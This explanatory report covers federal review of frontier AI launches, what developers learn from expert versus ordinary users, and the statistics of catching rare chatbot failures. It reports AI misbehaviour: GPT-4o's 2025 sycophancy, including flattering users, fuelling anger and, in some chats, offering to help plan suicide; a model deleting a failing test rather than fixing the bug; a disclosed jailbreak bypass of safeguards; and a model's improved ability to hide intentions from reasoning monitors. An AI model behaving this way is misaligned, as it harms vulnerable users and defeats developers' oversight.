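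The effect of the testing is much less clear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them, according to Quartz (2026). But neither Quartz nor Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported on the testing, identified a specific concern or a change to the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made Sol safer.

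On 7 July OpenAI announced the date of the public launch. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the company was also expanding the preview globally. The White House objected to the suggestion that it had approved the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Although that may be right in law, in practice OpenAI had adopted a narrow launch that it did not want and ended it once the government was satisfied.

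### How the two cases compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first users | Anthropic at launch; the government approved the organisations that first got Mythos 5 back | OpenAI proposed about 20 customers, and the administration approved them |
| Legal basis | Export-control law, applied in a letter to one company | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Published evidence | Anthropic's account of the bypass and its tests of other models | OpenAI's test results and a system card for the preview |

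The evidence in both cases came mainly from companies that wanted to sell the models. CAISI might have offered a more independent view, but administration officials had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

Commerce based its letter to Anthropic on two powers. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person.

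The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for the department. A foreign company could ask Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might gradually give the technology away. The essay replies that export rules already face a similar problem with ordinary software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada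 sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

### The case for and against stepping in

Officials feared that hackers would use these models to attack critical computer networks. Much of the argument for intervening came from Anthropic's own decision that the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that if people could easily get past those safeguards, Fable might pose a risk that would lead a government to act against any other technology. The government also had some reason to act quickly, because it could restore access later but could not undo an attack.

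Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found that the jailbreak created no danger beyond what other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed there was "any factual basis for this action". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying the same, but Stamos's review makes its account more credible.

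The way the dispute ended also counts against the original decision. Fable 5 came back online after Anthropic blocked one bypass technique, even though the company still expected people to find others. If one narrow bypass were enough to justify a withdrawal, the model should have stayed offline. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have learned from CAISI's tests that the safeguards were better than they had feared. In that case, the letter was an understandable error, but a few days of testing before the order might have prevented it.

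Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability. It might score high on ease of discovery, since Anthropic said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws.

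Anthropic had argued publicly that the government should have the power to stop a release, and it repeated the argument on the day of the shutdown. But it wanted Congress to pass a law setting out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department had acted through a private letter, without the review by other departments that an export licence normally gets. Kessler said the law required no such review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy in letters to single companies instead of through rules that apply to all.

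OpenAI had a different complaint. It accepted the preview as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders.

Informal control also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The government had published no criteria against which anyone could check how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and OpenAI was discussing with the administration whether the government might take a stake in the company. Neither fact shows that politics decided how officials treated the two companies. A simpler possible explanation is timing, since Fable 5 was already public when the bypass came to light, while officials could still ask OpenAI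 to wait.

### Federal review by December 2026

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the executive order classified the hacking tests and the threshold but not the framework. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August.

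Fortune (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly wanted companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. A review at that stage tests something close to what customers will use, but any serious problem it finds will be expensive to fix. Smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

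Developers can still decline to take part, but Kessler told Congress that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose makers did not follow the order's process. That gives companies a strong reason to volunteer. The Sol preview delayed the public launch by 13 days, while Fable 5 was offline for 19. Suppose a day of forced withdrawal harms a company three times as much as a day of delay, because customers already depend on the model. A 19-day withdrawal would then do as much harm as 57 days of delay, and a company would do better to accept a 13-day review if refusing carried more than about a 23% chance of such a withdrawal.

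OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, for government review. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman said that the review was voluntary, "But we of course did it," and called it productive. The interview does not cover how long the review took, what officials found or whether they influenced the choice of first users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, does not mention the review, though it includes unflattering results from OpenAI's own tests, such as Astra's greater ability to hide its intentions from the systems that monitor its reasoning.

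Axios reported that OpenAI also planned to extend Astra from selected organisations to paying subscribers "in the coming days", whereas Sol, which had a lower risk rating, had spent nearly two weeks in preview. Astra's review took place before any customer had access, which is closer to the sequence in the executive order. A review at that stage can delay a launch without the delay being visible in the order in which users get access.

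By autumn, federal review had become an expected step for OpenAI's most powerful models, and Anthropic had promised the government similar access to its own. It is less clear whether review is routine across the industry. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments. It is also unclear whether Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra went through federal review before their release in November.

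## What do developers learn from expert users, and what from the public?

The choice of a model's first users affects what the developer can learn, whether a company or a government makes that choice. Experts attempt harder tasks and can often explain what went wrong. Members of the public find uses the developer never planned for, misunderstand the product in ordinary ways, and sometimes come to rely on it emotionally. What the developer learns also depends on whether it reads people's complaints, counts their ratings or watches what they do.

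### Kinds of feedback

| Kind of feedback | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports | What went wrong, and sometimes why | Problems that people don't notice or don't bother to report |
| Ratings, such as thumbs up or down | Which answers people like, across millions of conversations | Whether an answer they liked was correct or good for them |
| A/B tests | Whether a change to the model caused a change in ratings or behaviour | Anything the developer didn't measure, and effects that take longer than the test |
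| Retention, meaning whether people come back | Whether people still find a use for the product | Why they come back, which could be need, habit or dependence |
| Analysis of conversations | What people actually use the chatbot for | What they did with the answer afterwards |

Expert users help developers most by writing detailed reports of problems. A programmer can report that a model deleted a failing test instead of fixing the bug, and attach the files, while someone planning a holiday may only be able to say that the answer wasn't useful. But an expert may know how to phrase a request in a way the model can handle, and then the developer never hears that the obvious phrasing fails.

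Ratings are hard to compare between groups that use a chatbot for different things. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a model judge from each user's next message whether the previous answer had satisfied them. Good results outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in small talk, games and personal reflection, but by only 2.7 to one in technical help. A chatbot's average could therefore rise without any improvement in the model if people chatted more and asked for less technical help. The judgements are also unreliable. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the research, points out that even human raters barely agreed about the quality of a conversation. Their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

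What people use a chatbot for can differ from what they say matters most to them. In November 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), but scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A developer that looked only at the sessions would learn what researchers already use Claude for but could miss what they most want it to do.

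Every method in the table also concerns people who use the product and the answers they get. A teacher whose pupils do their homework with ChatGPT is affected by it, but has no answers to rate. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of the feedback features in chatbots, argues that companies should spend less effort on matching answers to users' preferences and more on discussing with different groups of people what chatbots are for.

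### Lead users

The management scholar Eric von Hippel (1986) made the classic argument for listening to a few unusual customers. He observed that most people cannot say much about a very new kind of product because they judge it by what they already know. He cites a puzzle experiment in which 81% of the people who had learned a complicated method still used it when a simple one would do, while nobody in the untrained group used the complicated method.

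His answer was to study "lead users", who have a need now that most of the market will have months or years later, and who stand to benefit a lot from a solution. Someone who has a chatbot shorten 200 emails a day is a power user, but is a lead user only if they already need something that other people will soon need.

Von Hippel (1988), in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*, describes a test of the idea that he ran with Glen Urban, on software for designing printed circuit boards:

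1. They asked expert engineers which trend mattered most in the field, and settled on the packing of more components onto each board.
2. They surveyed 136 people who used such software and identified 38 as lead users. Of these, 87% had built their own design system, compared with 1% of the others.
3. They brought together experts from five lead-user firms to specify the best system they could, using only features that at least one of the firms had already built.
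4. They asked a wider group of users to compare this design with three alternatives, without saying where it came from.

Of those who answered, 78.6% ranked the experts' design first, and 4.9% ranked the best commercial system first. The design was the first choice of 92.3% of lead users and 80.5% of the others. Both figures are higher than the overall 78.6%, apparently because the comparison left out some respondents. People preferred the design to the best commercial system even at twice the price.

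One of the alternatives was a system for laying out curved boards, which a lead user had built for its own unusual products. Only 6.5% of the ordinary users surveyed made it their first choice. An expert's invention can meet wide demand or be of almost no use to anyone else, and von Hippel used the survey to distinguish the two.

The test had only 71 usable replies, and even its "ordinary" users were professionals who designed circuit boards. A programmer and a teenager asking a chatbot for advice about a friend have much less in common than the users in that test did. Von Hippel himself warned that early adopters generally differ significantly from the people who follow them.

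Anthropic may be a lead user of its own product. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the company could be a "leading indicator" of how AI will change work elsewhere. By August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for staff in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week, so employees began building tools to keep track of it. Few other organisations have this problem yet. If others come to rely on agents as heavily, they will probably want similar tools, and Anthropic will have a head start in designing them.

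### Do early testers resemble later customers?

Developers also use early testers to predict how well a product will work for everyone, and for that purpose the testers should be as typical as possible. Lead users are a good source of new ideas because their needs are unusual, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how often an average customer will run into trouble.

Software companies had this problem long before chatbots. Li, Kivett and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software*, note that companies have to adjust predictions based on beta testers, the first users outside the company, because those testers have different computers from later customers and use the software differently. Even when the computers match, the testers may come from a different mix of countries, so a company can estimate crashes well and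 still miss a bad translation.

A company can check which kinds of user are missing from its tests. In 2010 Mozilla surveyed people testing version 4 of its Firefox browser, partly to find such gaps and recruit people to fill them. More than 30,000 replied, but they were only about 7% of the testers. People who answer such a survey are probably keener than the other testers, who are already keener than most of the public.

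Country and language matter at least as much for a chatbot. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media account for 7.8% of messages worldwide, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A preview for Pro subscribers in the United States, such as OpenAI's preview of Operator, can reveal little about either group.

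### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published large studies of how people use their chatbots. Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT's consumer plans, and Anthropic (2026) reported on Claude in the March edition of its regular Economic Index. Both studies used AI models to sort conversations into categories so that researchers did not have to read them.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
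|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2024 to June 2025 | 5 to 12 February 2026 |
| Sample | About 1.1 million conversations, with one message from each | 1 million conversations from the Claude.ai website and the API |
| Work | 27% of messages in June 2025 | About 46% of conversations on the website |
| Outside work | 73% of messages in June 2025 | 42% personal and 12% coursework |
| Programming | 4.2% of messages | 35% of conversations, including other computer and mathematical tasks |

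ChatGPT looks like a general household product in these figures. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, finding information, or writing, and the writing requests were more often to improve a user's text than to produce a new one. Claude's users did far more technical work. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI classified messages by topic, while Anthropic matched conversations to the tasks of particular occupations. But this difference in method doesn't easily explain an eightfold gap. Chatterji and colleagues, who compared their results with older figures for Claude, also attributed the difference partly to the kinds of people who use each product.

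The ChatGPT sample leaves out people who said they were under 18, users who were not logged in, users who had opted out of training on their messages, banned accounts, and deleted conversations. There are good reasons for these exclusions, several related to privacy, but a developer looking for harm would especially want to know about children and banned users.

Outside researchers cannot easily fill such gaps. They can use public collections of conversations, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that these lean towards casual use. Earlier that year, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of Claude's users but collected the data itself.

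Experts are also moving away from the chat interface. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT's use to about 5% in the year to July 2025, perhaps because programmers had moved to coding agents and the API. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the figures to September 2026, omits Codex and business accounts, so it probably understates technical use. A company will increasingly need to study both its chatbot and its coding tool to learn about its most skilled users as well as everyone else.

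People can work very differently across products even when they want the same thing. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared how people used Claude to write a blog post or an article. The median conversation in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human instruction. A trial confined to Claude Code would be good for testing whether a model can finish a job alone, but bad for noticing whether it becomes repetitive or too agreeable in a long conversation.

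A trial that ran only from Monday to Friday would include too little personal use. Personal use of Claude in chat and Cowork rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical information.

New users are worth studying separately from experienced ones. In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was still about 4 points when Anthropic compared people with similar tasks, models and countries. Experienced users may have learned to work with Claude, or those who never got good results may have left. Either way, a developer that listens only to long-standing users will underestimate how often beginners fail.

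### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how badly different kinds of feedback can conflict when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, especially by being too flattering or agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

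OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It trained the model for these updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a request, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

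OpenAI then had three kinds of evidence about the finished update:

- **Automated tests** generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- **An A/B test** suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by how much they use the model.
- **Expert testers** inside the company, who knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, had doubts. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

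A few OpenAI employees were uneasy about an update that users liked. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, after two days of watching usage and reading feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

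Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts. That seems right for this update, but it is harder to turn into a rule because OpenAI has not said how often its testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well. If testers are uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence that any particular one is bad.

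A larger A/B test would not have helped much. More users make a rare failure easier to find, but this fault was common and OpenAI's sample was already reasonable. A bigger test would only have confirmed that people liked the new answers, when OpenAI needed to know whether the model was behaving well. OpenAI's experts could judge this using a description of good behaviour that ordinary users had never seen and had no reason to think about when they pressed a button.

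A longer test might have done better. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This works if people grow tired of flattery, but some may not. Many users were attached enough to GPT-4o to protest when GPT-5 replaced it that August. Retention doesn't show whether people keep using a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it.

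OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates. It would:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts
- sometimes run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try an update and give feedback before launch
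- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The first of these changes matters most, because it lets a well-founded worry stop a launch before anyone has numbers to support it. The alpha phase is less certain to help. Volunteer testers may be quick to notice flattery, but they are probably less likely than other users to be lonely or in distress, which is when flattery is most dangerous.

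OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Chatterji and colleagues classified only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, but people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that would be about 50 million a day. A company could run a long preview for programmers and see very few of these conversations.

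### Counting users or counting messages

When experts and the public disagree, a developer that wants a single score has to decide how much each group counts. Suppose that power users are 3% of a chatbot's users but send 30% of its messages, and that the developer tries out a change with these results:

| | Share of users | Share of messages | Approve of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 97% | 70% | 60% |
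| Power users | 3% | 30% | 20% |

If every user counts equally, approval is 0.97 × 60% + 0.03 × 20% = 58.8%. If every message counts equally, it is 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 20% = 48%. With the same user opinions, a developer that requires majority approval would launch the change under the first weighting and drop it under the second.

Overall approval falls below 50% when power users get more than a quarter of the weight, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If power users brought in half the company's revenue, approval weighted by revenue would be 40%.

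A company that simply adds up thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives the most weight to the people who rate most often, even if it doesn't mean to. Those people may be neither typical users nor experts. Chatterji and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by drawing two samples from the same group of about 130,000 people. One represented users in proportion to how much they wrote, while the other included at most six messages from each person.

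The right count depends on the change. Counting messages makes sense for a change that slows down each task a little, because people who do more tasks lose more time. Counting users makes more sense for a change to the chatbot's default manner, which affects every user. The most useful finding in this example, though, is that 60% of one group and 20% of the other liked the change. An average would hide that difference, which suggests making the change optional. Approval is also the wrong test for a change that could hurt people, and the GPT-4o update might well have passed that test on either count.

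### Do power users distort a product for everyone else?

A common objection to relying on power users is that they want things other people don't. They may ask for more settings, shorter answers and better coding. A company that listens mainly to them may neglect someone who wants help writing to their landlord, and may not notice because the users it hears from are satisfied.

Heavy users can easily dominate user research, as Anthropic's work shows. The June edition of its Economic Index included a survey of about 9,700 people, from which Anthropic had removed those with fewer than five recent sessions to make the results more reliable. About 30% of the rest worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. The index says that the survey does not represent the general population, but a product team working to a deadline might treat the same data as if it did.

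Supporters of starting with power users reply that other people will want the same things later, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI tracked a sample of people who opened ChatGPT accounts between October 2025 and May 2026, and found that after six months they sent 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. The growth in messages is the better evidence, because the number of tasks someone has ever tried can only go up. Cowork, which grew out of Claude Code, is a more specific example.

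But people who use a chatbot more do not necessarily use it as experts do. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that work-related use of the consumer product kept declining until the end of 2025. Newcomers explain only part of this shift, since Chatterji and colleagues found that the earliest users in their data had moved towards personal use almost as much as everyone else. These early users came to use ChatGPT more like the public, though they had probably moved some of their work to other tools.

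The reply therefore holds better for abilities than for defaults. Experts were the first to let an agent work on files for an hour, and the habit is spreading. But programmers have no advantage in deciding how warm a chatbot should sound, how much it should explain or what it should do when someone is upset. Even a new ability needs the last step of von Hippel's method, in which ordinary users compare the experts' idea with the alternatives. A manufacturer that skipped that step could have built its next product around curved circuit boards.

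## How many users does it take to find a rare failure?

A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations may never appear in a small trial but will happen thousands of times a day once hundreds of millions of people use the chatbot. Whether a developer sees it in time depends on both the number of conversations and who is having them.

### The chance of seeing it once

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the probability that it does not occur in a given conversation is 1 − *p*. The probability that it does not occur in any of *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

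Suppose a company gives a new model to 5,000 power users who each have 20 conversations a day, for a total of 100,000 conversations a day. If each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the trial will produce one failure a day on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63% on a given day, 86% over two days and 95% over three. A broad launch with 500 million conversations a day would produce about 5,000 failures a day, or one every 17 seconds.

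The trial becomes much less useful as failures get rarer:

| Failure rate | Chance that the trial shows it in a day | Time for a 95% chance | Cases a day after a broad launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 43 minutes | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 3 days | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 300 days | 50 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% | 82 years | One every two days |

### What a clean trial proves

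If the trial shows no failures, the developer can still estimate how high the failure rate *p* might be. The highest plausible rate is the one at which a trial of size *n* would show no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley, a Canadian statistician. A surgeon whose new operation has harmed none of the first 30 patients can rule out a complication rate above about 10%, but cannot rule out a rate of 5%.

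After 100,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 15,000 cases a day after a broad launch. The company would need 1.5 billion conversations without a failure to lower that limit to one case a day. The public would have that many conversations in three days, but the 5,000 power users would take 41 years.

The 15,000 cases a day is an upper limit, so it makes a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits in later decisions to be conservative can backfire. They prefer to combine the trial results with what people already know, though the answer then depends on the starting assumption. If the developer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, it will expect about 5,000 cases a day after 100,000 conversations without a failure.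 Another standard starting assumption for an unknown rate gives 2,500. A developer whose previous model failed this way twice in 10 million conversations has good reason to expect far fewer, unless it has changed whatever was preventing the failure.

The rule also requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains. Chatbot trials often break this condition. Twenty conversations with the same person are not independent if the failure depends on that person's age or state of mind. In the worst case, the trial amounts to 5,000 observations, one for each user, and finding no failures shows only that the failure affects fewer than about 3 people in 5,000. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, that could be 480,000 people. Running the trial for another month with the same users would hardly lower this limit.

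### People who are missing from the trial

Adding users doesn't help if the failure happens only to a kind of person the company hasn't let in. Suppose it happens only to people in crisis, who account for 1 in 1,000 of the public's conversations, and the model fails in 1 in 100 of those. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000, as before. If power users have such conversations a tenth as often as the public, the chance of seeing the failure in the trial on a given day falls from 63% to just under 10%. If nobody in the trial is in crisis, the chance is zero, however many users the trial has.

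OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show each of three signs of serious distress. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* applied the first percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column shows the results of this calculation for all three percentages.

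| Possible sign, October 2025 | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, counting any suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding up the last column would count some users more than once. The percentages describe how users appeared in their conversations and don't show that ChatGPT caused their distress or responded badly. OpenAI called them initial estimates and warned that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. They appear to be the latest such figures it has published.

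In a trial with 5,000 randomly chosen users, only three or four would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the chatbot responded badly to one in ten of them, the trial would have only a 30% chance of including a bad response that week. A preview for programmers would probably reach even fewer people with these symptoms.

Teenagers are easier to leave out completely, since several of the previews described earlier were open only to adults. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Parents can link their accounts and receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

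For *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably finished by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The only accounts that produced alerts contained weeks of sensitive conversations.

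The dispute shows why a trial's length matters as well as its size. A thousand testers who each spend an afternoon with a chatbot cannot show what it does after three weeks with the same unhappy teenager. Very long sessions are also uncommon. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. By the rule of three, a developer would need at least 150 randomly chosen teenage users to be 95% sure of including one who does.

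### Somebody has to notice

A failure can happen thousands of times without the developer knowing. In 2025, ChatGPT told some users that their ideas were brilliant and offered to help them talk to spirits or plan a suicide. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not see how often this happened because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

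The formula can account for this by including *d*, the share of failures that somebody recognises. The chance of detecting at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. When people recognise one failure in five, the power-user trial has an 18% chance of detecting the failure on a given day, down from 63%. When nobody is looking for the failure and no user complains, *d* is zero, and a broad launch could produce 5,000 cases a day without the company detecting any of them.

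Developers can raise *d* by choosing which conversations to examine. OpenAI had AI models search past conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then asked whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's rules for model behaviour, so reviewers who read them would find problems about twice as fast as if they read at random, though they would still spend much of their time on false alarms. This method would also miss many problems in conversations where the user stayed cheerful, which often happens when the chatbot flatters the user.

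### The cost of finding out in public

A broad launch finds rare failures quickly because it exposes so many people to them. The harm done before a fix is roughly the number of conversations per day, times the failure rate, times the harm per failure, times the days needed to detect and fix the problem.

Suppose the same failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. The company recognises the pattern after 20 cases, needs seven days to repair the model, and keeps it available to its current users during the repair. It can launch to everyone immediately, or start with the 5,000 power users for a week, add a random 1% of the public for another week, and then admit everyone else.

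| | Immediate launch | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| When the company recognises the failure | After six minutes | About six hours into the second step |
| Cases by then | 20 | 20 |
| Cases during the repair | 35,000 | 350 |
| Total | About 35,000 | About 370 |

The three-step launch causes about 1% of the harm, but the power users account for little of that reduction. They produce about seven cases in their week, too few for the company to see a pattern. The second step prevents most of the harm because it includes ordinary people in normal proportions, and few of them have the model while engineers fix it.

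The result depends mainly on the assumption that the company discovers the failure before the last step. If the second step admitted only paying adults and the failure affected only teenagers, the three-step launch would lead to the same 35,000 cases as an immediate launch, two weeks later. The comparison also changes if recognizing the failure takes a certain amount of time rather than a certain number of cases, for example because people slip into delusions gradually. If it took three weeks from the start of either launch, an immediate launch would cause 140,000 cases. The three-step launch would cause about 70,000, because everyone would already have had the model for a week by then.

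Repair time matters less to the comparison, because doubling it roughly doubles the harm in both plans, but it greatly affects the total. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o once it had decided to, but much longer to improve responses to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was still working on better tests of these responses when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and it deployed an improved model on 3 October, about eight weeks later. At 5,000 cases a day, eight weeks would mean 280,000 cases.

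Severity can matter more than any of these numbers. A single answer that helped somebody make a nerve agent would do more harm than 35,000 clumsy summaries, and a company can't wait for 20 such answers before acting. Learning from use is therefore the wrong method for failures this severe, however many users there are.

Going slowly can also do harm when the new model is safer than the old one. Clinicians who compared the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Suppose an old model fails in 3 of every 100,000 conversations and its replacement fails in 1. Each day of delay then causes 10,000 extra failures among people still using the old model, so the two-week expansion would cause nearly 140,000, far more than it prevents. The three-step launch is safer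 only if the company has reason to fear that the new model is worse in some respect.

### Expanding by task or kind of user

Most software companies release a new feature to a random 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. In *Your AI Feature Ramp Is Rolling Out on the Wrong Axis*, Pan describes a team that went from 1% to 50% of users over four weeks while average quality scores stayed level. But one customer, whose research work had the AI use six tools, had been getting corrupted results since the 10% step.

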